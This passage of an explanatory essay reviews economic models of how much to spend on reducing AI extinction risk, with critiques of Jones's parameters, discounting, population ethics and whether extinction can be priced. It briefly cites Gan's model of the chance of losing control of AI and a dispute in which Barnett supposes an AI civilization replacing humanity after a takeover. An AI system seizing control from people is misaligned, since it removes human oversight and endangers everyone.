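where k is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending at all. φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, however much people spend. ξ is the part of this removable share that one full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones starts with δ₀ at 1% and sets both φ and ξ to one half. A year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's lowers it to 0.625%, and unlimited money would lower it to 0.5%.

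The first two columns of figures below are Jones's results. The last column is a check on them, calculated by multiplying the reduction in risk by the full 180 years of consumption and spreading the value over the ten years of spending.

| Case | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains | Value of the reduction, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% | 6.0 |
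| Spending less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2 | 0.93% | 1.3 |
| Spending more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5 | 0.57% | 7.8 |
| Less of the risk removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9 | 0.93% | 1.2 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% | 2.0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% | 14.4 |

Recommended spending is lower when effectiveness, ξ, is 0.2 or 0.8 than when it is 0.5. At 0.2, spending drops by more than half because the money achieves too little. At 0.8, it drops because a smaller sum already removes most of the removable risk.

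The best budget is zero when

ξ · T · W < 1

where T is the number of years of spending and W is what people would pay to be rid of the whole removable risk, in years of GDP. W is 0.6 at baseline, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Jones concludes that the cases for spending nothing essentially combine a low risk with ineffective spending. The formula is less demanding than that, since only the product matters. In Jones's own examples, making ξ or φ five times smaller is enough to bring the budget to zero, and so is lowering the initial risk to 0.1%, with everything else unchanged.

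A larger problem, shown in the table's last column, is that in every row the spending costs more than the risk reduction is worth. In the paper's introduction, Jones estimates that avoiding the entire 1% risk could justify spending 5–10% of income a year for one or two decades. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% a year for a decade, which would remove only a third of that risk. The discrepancy comes from the T in the condition. Ten years of spending remove more risk than one year does, but they also cost ten times as much, and the model compares the benefit of all ten years with the cost of one.

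If the cost of every year counts, T drops out and the condition for spending nothing becomes roughly ξ · W < 1. At baseline the left side is 0.3, or 0.42 without Jones's approximation, so the best budget is zero. The 1.8% from the cautious rule likewise becomes 0.18% a year over a decade. Large safety budgets can still be justified, but only if the initial risk is well above the 1% that Jones presented as sufficient. With φ and ξ still at one half, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at 5%, the median in the survey of AI researchers, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year.

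### What the simulations add

Because φ and ξ are guesses, Jones solved the model ten million times with different values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. Every value within a range was equally likely. The recommended budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones raised the top of the risk range from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

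Jones can defend this exercise by pointing out that its ranges include skeptical assumptions. Even counting the runs that assume safety money is nearly useless, spending is justified in most runs. If a conclusion holds across most of what reasonable people believe, they don't have to agree on the exact numbers first.

But Jones chose the ranges by judgment, just like the baseline values. The 33.1% is the share of the chosen ranges in which the formula gives zero, not the probability that safety spending is pointless. Changing one end of one range multiplied the average budget by two and a half without any new evidence about AI. The ranges for φ and ξ cover nearly every possible value, but in choosing them Jones still assumed that, on average, money can remove half the danger and a year's GDP would remove half of that. A skeptic who thinks ξ is almost certainly below 0.05 has no reason to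 accept the average.

A planner who doesn't know which run describes the real world should compare what each possible budget would gain and lose across all the runs, rather than average the budgets they recommend. If half the runs recommend nothing and half recommend 16%, the average is 8%, but the best budget could be well above or below that. The simulations also use the same formula as the baseline, which doesn't count the cost of every year. If it did, most of the runs with risks of up to 2% would recommend spending nothing.

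Jones has continued to defend the general conclusion. In a January 2026 interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put it at 1% of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

### AI development without safety work

Using the curve also requires knowing its starting point, δ₀, which is the risk from AI that companies develop with no safety spending. It's hard to say what that would mean. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it easier to control, but also makes it a product people will pay for, so a company unconcerned about extinction would do it anyway. Lashkari raises this as a problem with the choice in the model, because most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops. Jones's list of possible strategies includes slowing down and concentrating on narrow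 uses such as medical research. Both would reduce growth, and the model doesn't include lost growth in safety spending.

Surveys don't supply δ₀ either. Researchers who put the risk at 5% presumably account for the safety work they expect companies to do. Suppose δ₀, the risk without any such work, is 6.7%, half of it is removable, and the expected work removes half of the removable part. The forecast is then 5%, and further spending can remove at most another 1.7 points. A modeler who mistakes the 5% for δ₀ will think that further spending can remove 2.5 points.

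The same difficulty arises for people who want to regulate AI research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work that a limit on improving AI should cover. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss some capability research. This is sensible for a regulator, but in a cost-benefit model it would understate what companies already spend on safety and so overstate what each dollar had achieved.

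A newer model shows how much the overlap matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. At full speed, the chance of losing control of AI is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%.

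Gan didn't measure how productive safety research is. The model uses the value at which a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is another judgment from the same example, so the fall to 51% depends on what someone thinks a pause would achieve. Gan says the results are not estimates of real probabilities. When Gan varies the assumptions, a fixed safety share of 14.5% lowers the risk from 51% to 31% if safety research is one and a half times as productive, but only from 98.6% to 98.1% if safety research is weak, carries over poorly to stronger models and also speeds up capability.

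This last possibility, that safety work makes AI more capable, causes the most trouble for a regulator who has to commit to a fixed rule in advance. Without it, a regulator who doesn't know how safety research works faces at most 0.15 percentage points more risk than one who makes an informed choice from the same set of rules. With it, the difference can reach 5.9 points. Gan also proves that moving computing power from capability research to safety research can increase the danger. If the safety work produces no useful knowledge and existing models are dangerous to run, slower progress only prolongs the exposure. None of Jones's ten million runs allows for safety spending that increases risk.

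### What is known about actual spending

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about how much money and computing power go into safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, one of the few first-hand accounts, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026. Gan points out that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic also cautions that the share doesn't measure the total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models.

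Philanthropic funding is easier to count. The figures in *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who give or seek grants, add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of them are estimates, some money may be counted twice, and the totals exclude companies' and governments' own spending. Even the 2026 total is less than a hundredth of the $310 billion that Jones has in mind. Lashkari put all investment in AI at about 1% of US GDP in 2025, so Jones's minimum for safety would have matched the country's entire investment in AI.

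Growiec and Prettner conclude from a similar gap that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". In their model, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the very low risk suggested by the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they compare risky AI with a world in which the payment guarantees a good outcome. The 10% therefore measures what perfect safety would be worth to the planner, not how much a real research budget would reduce the risk.

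A defender of more spending can answer that it only has to lower the risk slightly. Jones ended the August 2025 slides with a much smaller figure than the model's, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, and called it straightforward to justify. That is about $300 for each American. At $10 million a life, spending it once is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.997%, even if only American lives count. On Jones's baseline curve, the money would achieve less than half of that reduction. The first $100 billion could easily do better than the curve implies, since researchers would start with the most promising projects. But no forecast or survey is precise enough to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.997%.

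## Ethical choices inside the model's parameters

Even if everyone agreed on the risk of extinction and on how much safety work would lower it, some numbers in a cost-benefit model would still depend on the planner's values. Critics object that these numbers look like measurements, so readers may not notice that choosing them means taking a position on moral questions, such as how much a gain to the rich is worth and whether people not yet born count.

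### Curvature

Jones fits every version of the utility function to the same observed value of life, yet the break-even risk for AI that brings 10% growth ranges from 1.9% to 35% across versions. The table shows the well-being each version assigns to different levels of consumption. The version with a γ of 1.01 is almost log utility.

| Curvature γ | Today | Twice as rich | Ten times as rich | Ceiling | Break-even risk, 10% growth |
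|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6 | 6.69 | 8.28 | 106 | 35% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.375 | 6.495 | 6.5 | 1.9% |

At today's consumption, the three formulas also give the same value for the well-being that a little more consumption would add. The value of a statistical life can't show which formula is right, because it reflects how people trade small risks for small sums of money near their present standard of living. The formulas diverge at levels of consumption that hardly anyone has experienced, where their results depend on the choice of γ rather than on evidence.

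Some evidence from people's behavior does bear on γ. Studies that compare people with different incomes find that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5–1% when income rises by 1%. In Jones's model this percentage equals γ + 1/v, or γ plus one sixth, so Lashkari infers a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, which is below every value Jones uses. At any γ up to 0.8, a planner with Jones's usual discounting would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for permanent 10% growth, because well-being would grow at least as fast as the planner discounts it. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) puts people's measured γ at about 1.5 and notes that log utility leads to very risky investments.

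Jones prefers values of γ above 1 partly because he dislikes what lower values imply. That is a reasonable basis for rejecting a parameter value. But a modeler who does so has used a moral judgment about acceptable risk to choose γ, and can't cite the resulting break-even risk as independent support for that judgment.

A planner also uses γ to compare people. An extra dollar for someone with half the average consumption counts twice as much as a dollar for the average person at γ = 1, four times as much at γ = 2 and eight times at γ = 3. People's gambles with their own money don't show how much priority the poor should have. Because the formula uses the same number for risk and inequality, it can't represent a planner who cares a great deal about inequality but little about risk.

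### The zero point for death

Jones sets the value of death at zero by convention and uses what Americans pay for safety to decide how far above zero to place life, which gives odd results for much poorer people. At γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, which is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. The threshold is about $11,100 at γ = 3 and about $100 under log utility. Billions of people live on less than $5,700. Taken literally, the formula implies that their lives are worse than death, and a planner who applied it worldwide would count their extinction as a gain. Jones doesn't draw this conclusion, and he cites a reason why a year of life should never be worth less than the consumption in it, which is that anyone would give up their consumption in order to have their consumption. At γ = 2, his formula breaks that rule below about $11,400.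 The higher values of γ that make a planner careful with American lives therefore also lead the planner to undervalue the lives of poor people.

A modeler could fix this by choosing a different constant for poor countries. But how much poor people spend on safety would be a doubtful guide to that constant, since they spend less partly because they have less money.

### Discounting and longer lives

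Lower discounting puts more weight on the future, so it might seem bound to make a planner more cautious about extinction. In Jones's paper it can have the opposite effect. These are his break-even risks for AI that brings unlimited consumption:

| Curvature γ | Usual discounting | Usual discounting, AI halves mortality | Low discounting | Low discounting, AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
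| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

At γ = 2, if AI only makes people rich, the planner who cares more about the future accepts a risk of 3.1% instead of 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same planner accepts 91%.

The discount rate ρ, the birth rate b and the death rate m appear in the formula only as the combined rate ρ − b + m. One point of well-being a year for everyone is worth 1 divided by this rate. With low discounting, ρ − b is −0.45%, so a death rate of 1% gives a combined rate of 0.55%, and the point is worth 182. Halving the death rate to 0.5% lowers the combined rate to 0.05%, and the point is then worth 2,000.

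At γ = 2, a year of life with unlimited consumption is worth 7. With unchanged mortality, the total is 7 × 182, or 1,273, compared with 1,234 without AI. These totals are close because ordinary growth would also bring people near the maximum of 7, with most of a long future left to enjoy it. With halved mortality, the total is 14,000, so the break-even risk is 1 − 1,234/14,000, or 91%. Jones chose −0.45% to keep the sums finite. The break-even risk would be 84% at −0.40% and 100% at −0.50%.

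If ρ is zero, the population has a birth rate of 0.45%. With a death rate of 1%, it shrinks by 0.55% a year and produces 182 more years of life per person alive today before it dies out. With a death rate of 0.5%, it shrinks by only 0.05% a year and produces 2,000. Most of those 2,000 years belong to people not yet born, and the planner counts them. If the planner counted only people alive today, still without discounting, the break-even risk would be 52%.

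Jones was aware that the fixed birth rate might drive the result, so he gave a simpler case in which N people are born every year and each lives for LE years. Without discounting, welfare is

(1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c)

Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles this total, so the planner accepts up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. An earlier draft by Jones works through this example with numbers. In a world that lasts 10,000 years, with a million births a year, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the population from 100 million to 200 million. A planner who takes the gamble accepts a 50% chance that nearly ten billion people will never be born. The planner is indifferent because half as many lives, each twice as long, contain the same number of years. By the same formula, AI that doubled the number of births but did not change lifespans would also justify a 50% risk.

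In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He therefore assumes that additional years are worth less as a life gets longer, with a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of research in health economics. Applied to Jones's case, this would lower the justified risk from 50% to about 40%. In the version that Houlden describes, with separate discount rates for people's own lives and for later generations, the 91% figure disappears. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of about 25%.

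Surveys and markets provide some evidence of how impatient people are within their own lives, but they can't show how much weight a planner should give to someone born in 2150. Houlden also notes that a 1% annual risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect on the calculation as a 1% discount rate. A planner who expects many dangers therefore has less reason to prevent any one of them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) states this problem in its subtitle, "Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It".

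### People who do not yet exist

In Jones's formula, one percentage point more births has exactly the same effect as one point less discounting, but measuring the birth rate can't show whether an additional person makes the world better. harsimony found it strange that AI in this model could double lifespans without affecting births, and so let AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk rose from 30% in Jones's version to 52%, and even faster growth would push it past 100%. harsimony then made each addition to the population count for less than the one before. The acceptable risk fell to 36% with a logarithmic formula and to 8% with a more sharply curved one. The 36% deserves little weight because it depends on treating today's population as 1, and entering eight billion instead would lower it sharply.

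In the safety-spending model, Jones gives future people a separate term, which he sets to zero in the baseline. He then adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each member at twice a present-day American, because they would have a whole life ahead and the average American is about 40. This triples the value of survival and raises the best budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year. In the simulations, the average best budget rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs in which the best budget is zero falls from 33% to 15%. If the cost of every year of spending counts, adding the future generation raises the best budget from zero to about 2.5% of GDP. Jones acknowledges that choosing a weight for future people raises complicated philosophical issues.

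Bostrom, by contrast, counts only people who already exist. If they have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would give them 1,400, building it increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the threshold is 33%. He then adds safety progress, discounting and other complications, and finds that a short delay is often best. The effect of discounting again depends on the assumptions. It favors waiting if AI only lengthens life, but it can favor haste if AI also makes life much better, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

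Bostrom also considers giving priority to people who are worse off. This tends to favor launching earlier, since the sick, the old and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But someone who thinks a life is essentially complete at about seventy would give more weight to the young, who could lose the years before that, and would favor launching later. Bostrom rejects that view, though data on lifespans could not refute it.

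In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this calculation first and leaving future generations for later work. He worries that politicians and AI executives will treat the results as advice. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the existing-people view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more complex ethics, worth examining separately.

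Another defense of giving the future little weight is practical. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years, so planners should rely on effects they can foresee. He would accept a one-year delay to AI that lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die waiting. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, while cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the people alive today. On these numbers, Barnett's conclusion holds unless future people together count for about seven times as much as everyone alive today.

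Barnett also argues that if AI destroyed humanity, an AI civilization might replace it, so the distant future would not be empty. A commenter replied that such a future would almost certainly be better or worse than a human one, and that even a small difference would become enormous over billions of years. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover might only postpone it. Their dispute depends partly on facts and partly on whether AI systems could matter morally, and Jones's formula would represent both questions with the same weight on the future.

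### The charge of hidden value judgments

Economists have argued about values in their own work for almost a century. In 1932, Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can show that one person gains more satisfaction than another, so anyone who adds up well-being across people relies on an ethical premise. The social planner's objective is such a sum, so it includes this premise before anyone chooses a value for γ. In 1928, Frank Ramsey, who founded the theory of how much a society should save, called it "ethically indefensible" to value well-being less merely because it comes later.

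The best-known dispute of this kind concerned climate change. Economists commonly discount future consumption at a rate of ρ + γg, where ρ is the discount for time alone, g is the growth rate, and γ determines how much to discount because people in the future will be richer. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1%, to account for the chance that humanity would not survive, and γ at 1. With growth of 1.3%, his rate was 1.4%. William Nordhaus argued that the rate should match the returns people earn on investments. He used 1.5% for ρ and 2 for γ, which gives 5.5% with 2% growth. Preventing $1 million of damage in a hundred years is worth about $250,000 today at Stern's rate and less than $5,000 at Nordhaus's. Most of their disagreement about how urgently to cut emissions came from their choice of discount rate.

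A higher γ favors doing less about climate change, because the people who benefit later will be richer, but it favors caution in Jones's model of AI risk, because the riches that AI offers add little to well-being. A planner therefore can't choose a "cautious" γ without first knowing what the danger is.

Philosophers of science make a related argument about inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgments because evidence is never complete, and how much they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide. Jones largely follows Jeffrey's advice by publishing results for several values of γ, but he still has to decide which errors to guard against. In the safety-spending paper, he calls extinction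 risks of 0–2% "relatively conservative", meaning they are unlikely to exaggerate the case for spending, whereas someone more afraid of spending too little would call a high estimate conservative.

### Whether behavior can supply the values

Defenders of the models reply that a formula makes value judgments easier to find. harsimony argues that explicit models generally improve debates, and the 91% result supports this. Readers can trace that result to the counting of life-years because Jones published every step. They could not do the same with an expert's overall impression.

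Jones also varied γ, discounting and mortality, and reported how much the results changed. This answers the charge of concealment well, but readers still have to choose among 35%, 4.9% and 1.9%. Varying the parameters also doesn't change the form of the welfare measure. In every case, Jones's planner adds up years of life, each scored by consumption. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that a goal stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves out much of what would make life after advanced AI good.

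Another reply is that people's behavior limits the choice of parameters. The value of a statistical life does rule out some numbers, since a planner who valued a year of an American's life at a week's consumption would contradict what Americans do. But spending on asteroid defense shows that this evidence can be hard to use. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion and roughly halved its risk of devastation by an asteroid. The reduction over ten years is about 12 in a million for 340 million people, which implies a value of $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. Yet only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defense. Chevalier suggests that people may see extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may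 find tiny probabilities hard to judge. An economist who believes the second explanation will use the $7.5 million and disregard the asteroid budget, so someone still has to decide whether a given behavior reflects people's values or their mistakes.

Even perfect evidence of this kind would only show what risks people accept for themselves. A worker who takes $1,000 to bear a 1-in-10,000 risk of death hasn't agreed that a neighbor should bear it for the same price. Haggstrom therefore asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he considers it paternalistic to override them for their own good.

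Future people can neither consent to risks nor buy safety. Following Nordhaus's approach, a planner could include them by inferring from saving and investment how much living people care about later generations. This assumes that living people are entitled to decide how much future people's interests count, which no study of saving could show.

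## Whether human extinction can be priced

Economists estimate the value of a life from what people pay to slightly reduce small risks to themselves. Jones applies that value to a much larger risk that threatens everyone at once. Critics raise three independent objections: a price for small risks may not hold for large ones, extinction is worse than the sum of eight billion deaths, and nobody should trade human survival for consumption at any price.

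### From small risks to large ones

The value of a life is usually estimated from tiny changes in risk. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that researchers ask a sample of citizens what they would pay to lower their chance of dying this year, often by 1 in 10,000, or look at what people spend on bike helmets and airbags and at the extra wages of workers who service nuclear reactors. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. An extinction risk of 1% is a hundred times larger than the risk in the typical question, and a risk of 10% is a thousand times larger. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, defends such figures as a way to value small reductions in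 risk, not as a market price for a particular person's life.

The running example shows what happens when the risk grows. Well-being is 7 − 1/c, and life today scores 6. To accept a once-for-all extinction risk δ, people need a level of consumption c at which

(1 − δ) · (7 − 1/c) = 6

Offsetting a 1% risk requires well-being to rise to 6.06, which takes about 6.5% more consumption. A 10% risk requires well-being to rise to 6.67, which takes triple the consumption. Above 14.3%, no increase in consumption is enough. With a straight-line price, each percentage point of risk would instead cost 6% of consumption, since a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and a 10% risk would cost only 60%.

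The table extends the comparison to the other standard formulas. It shows how much additional consumption, for life, would make up for each risk.

| Extinction risk | Straight-line price | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% | no amount |
| 15% | 90% | 188% | no amount | no amount |

The four columns hardly differ at a risk of 1%, so an economist could use any of them. At 10%, the answers range from 60% to no amount at all, and the economist again can't use the value of a statistical life to tell which is right.

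When people pay to remove a danger, the straight line instead gives too high a figure, because they can't give up more than they have. With γ at 2, people facing an extinction risk δ would give up at most a share 6δ/(1 + 6δ) of their consumption to eliminate it. That share is 5.7% for a 1% risk and 37.5% for a 10% risk, for which the straight line would again give 60%. Multiplying the value of a statistical life by a large risk therefore understates the compensation people would need to accept the danger and overstates what they would pay to prevent it.

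This objection mainly weakens the simplified calculations. Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk assumes that the price rises in proportion to the risk, but the full models use the curved formulas. The objection also depends on how much a policy changes the risk, rather than on how large the risk is. Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would lower each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points over ten years. That is a reduction of roughly 1 in 18,000 a year, well within the range researchers have studied.

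Even for modest changes, though, one can't simply add the prices of separate dangers. In a summary of work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, the American Economic Association gives the example of a society that has eliminated the threat of catastrophic climate change. That society should be willing to pay somewhat less than before to deflect an asteroid, because it can tolerate more risk elsewhere.

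### Extinction and the sum of deaths

At the end of the 2023 working paper, Jones admits that the planner treats "10% of the population dies each period" the same as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. From an individual's standpoint, "both involve a 10% chance of dying." With eight billion people alive, both also mean 800 million expected deaths. Jones adds that many people feel the two risks should not be symmetric, and that this view could lead to more cautious thresholds.

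Treating deaths from AI and deaths from disease as equivalent matters most when AI also cures diseases. In later slides, Jones (2025) reasons that each person dies either of cancer or of AI, so it is "just total risk that matters." This is why even a cautious planner accepts a much larger risk if AI also halves mortality. Governments do not always value deaths equally. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths in accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant.

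In Jones's richer model, the symmetry holds even when the planner counts future generations, because population changes at a fixed percentage rate. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity therefore leaves every later generation a tenth smaller. Real populations, however, can recover. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, and Europe later had far more people than before. If the population can recover, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity may have very little effect on the distant future, while a 10% chance of extinction still reduces the expected number of future lives by a tenth.

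In a thought experiment, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. If only the number of deaths matters, the first war is almost as bad as the second. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and civilization might last for a very long time.

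Pricing that long future produces sums that nobody could pay. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports an estimate of 3 quadrillion future humans over 50 million years. Valued at just $50,000 each, their lives would be worth $150 quintillion, which would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a catastrophic asteroid strike. That is more than nine times the world economy.

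On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never come into existence lose nothing, so these future people add nothing to the harm of extinction. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone alive, but only slightly worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Jones's baseline for safety spending fits this view well because it adds up individual deaths.

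Other philosophers doubt that deaths and lost future well-being account for everything bad about extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes recent arguments that humanity's existence has value in itself, apart from the welfare of the people in it. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that extinction any time soon would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone. The prices that economists infer from wages include none of these considerations.

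Chevalier mentions that philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad at all and cites Torbjörn Tännsjö, but Tännsjö sets out the case for indifference in order to reject it. *Who Cares?* (Tännsjö 2021) distinguishes pessimists, who think most lives contain more bad than good, from "actualists," who hold that morality concerns only people who exist at some time. Actualists reason that there will be a last generation whatever anyone does, and that nobody will be around afterwards to complain that it came too early. Deep ecologists value the variety of species and think other species might gain from a much smaller human population.

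Tännsjö thinks it is of the utmost importance that happy life continues. He endorses a "total" view, on which more happy lives make the world better, even though it implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and much happier one. He would also tolerate a temporary global despotism if civilization could not survive otherwise. Few economists who add a term for future people to their formulas would accept these conclusions.

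Most people's first reaction is closer to the view of Jones's planner than to Parfit's, as Parfit predicted. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the step from 80% to everyone was larger than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The shares rose to 50% and 39% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% and 67% when they described a wonderful future that extinction would prevent.

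People in the majority could give these answers and still regard extinction as worse than the sum of its deaths. Suppose someone counts every death equally and adds a penalty for the loss of humanity's future. That person will find the first 80% of deaths worse than the last 20% plus the penalty, unless the penalty is worse than the deaths of 60% of humanity. The majority's answers are therefore compatible with extinction being up to 1.6 times as bad as the deaths alone.

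A modeler can include such a penalty by scoring extinction below zero. In the running example, making extinction 1.6 times as bad lowers the break-even risk from 14.3% to 9.4%, and making it ten times as bad lowers it to 1.6%. But the modeler can't derive the multiplier from the value of a statistical life, and people's own multiplier seems to depend on what a researcher has just asked them to think about.

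### What spending on asteroids reveals

Chevalier uses the US asteroid budget to estimate a value of $0.75 million per American life. The estimate divides $3 billion by about 4,100, the expected number of lives saved over ten years if NASA has halved a 2.4-in-a-million annual risk of an impact devastating the country. Jones uses $7.5 million instead of the usual $10 million because an AI catastrophe would come in about ten years, when today's average 40-year-old would have 30 years left to live instead of 40.

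The gap is probably smaller than tenfold. About 40% of Chevalier's annual risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but the calculation counts each one as killing every American. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still only a sixth of Jones's figure. But counting everyone on earth who benefits would lower it to about $50,000.

A low cost per life also doesn't prove a low value. A family that buys a $20 smoke alarm might gladly have paid $2,000 for it. Spending shows an upper limit on that value only if people turn down further protection at a known price. Chevalier assumes that more money would have bought more safety at the same rate, and acknowledges that the implied value would be higher if the technology has diminishing returns.

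If the gap is real, it matters which of Chevalier's two explanations is right: that people mind extinction less than the sum of individual deaths, or that they misjudge tiny probabilities.

Survey evidence counts against the first explanation. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of respondents in the United States and China called extinction within a century bad, and fewer than one in ten called it good. In a sample of 185 Americans, the median respondent wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction. Another group ranked preventing extinction only sixth among eight public priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But they ranked it above preventing car crashes, for which the government values a life at more than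 ten times the figure Chevalier infers from asteroid defense.

The second explanation has only limited support. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, including practice with unlikely disasters, and their priorities did not change. Other participants first considered a danger to a city of a million people. This lowered the probability at which they said extinction should become society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change their actual priorities. Brief exercises may be too weak to correct a lifelong difficulty with small numbers. Still, if poor arithmetic were the main obstacle, the exercises would probably have changed participants' priorities somewhat.

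The survey also suggests an explanation that Chevalier doesn't consider. The median American respondent thought the world already spends 2% of its income on preventing extinction, which would be more than $2 trillion a year. Someone who believes that has little reason to demand a larger asteroid budget. The budget then reflects what legislators chose while few voters were paying attention, which makes it weak evidence of how bad anyone thinks extinction would be.

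### Refusing to trade survival for consumption

Some critics would reject a price on human extinction even if economists could measure it perfectly. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different things in different ways. They use and exchange commodities, but they owe other people respect, which a sum of money can't express. On this view, wages for dangerous work don't reveal what a life is worth even to the worker, who may take the job because their family needs the income. People's choices as employees or shoppers also don't settle what they would think right as citizens.

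Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling made a similar case against pricing lives in environmental policy. In *The $6.1 Million Question* (2002), they criticized the dollar value that American regulators then assigned to a life. A worker can, in principle, turn down a risky job, but people who drink polluted water have made no such bargain. In *Pricing the Priceless*, they explain that calling life priceless means that converting lives into dollars is a poor way to decide how much protection people should have. It does not commit anyone to spending infinite sums on protecting life.

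Extinction makes the problem of consent harder, because nobody can move away from the danger and nobody will be left to compensate. Any compensation has to be offered in advance, as a promise of higher consumption if things go well. The table above shows why a single promise can't satisfy everyone. To accept a 10% risk, a person with log utility would want nearly twice today's consumption, one with γ = 2 would want three times as much, and one with γ = 3 would refuse any offer. A planner who maximizes total welfare can override the most cautious people, while a rule of unanimous consent would give them a veto.

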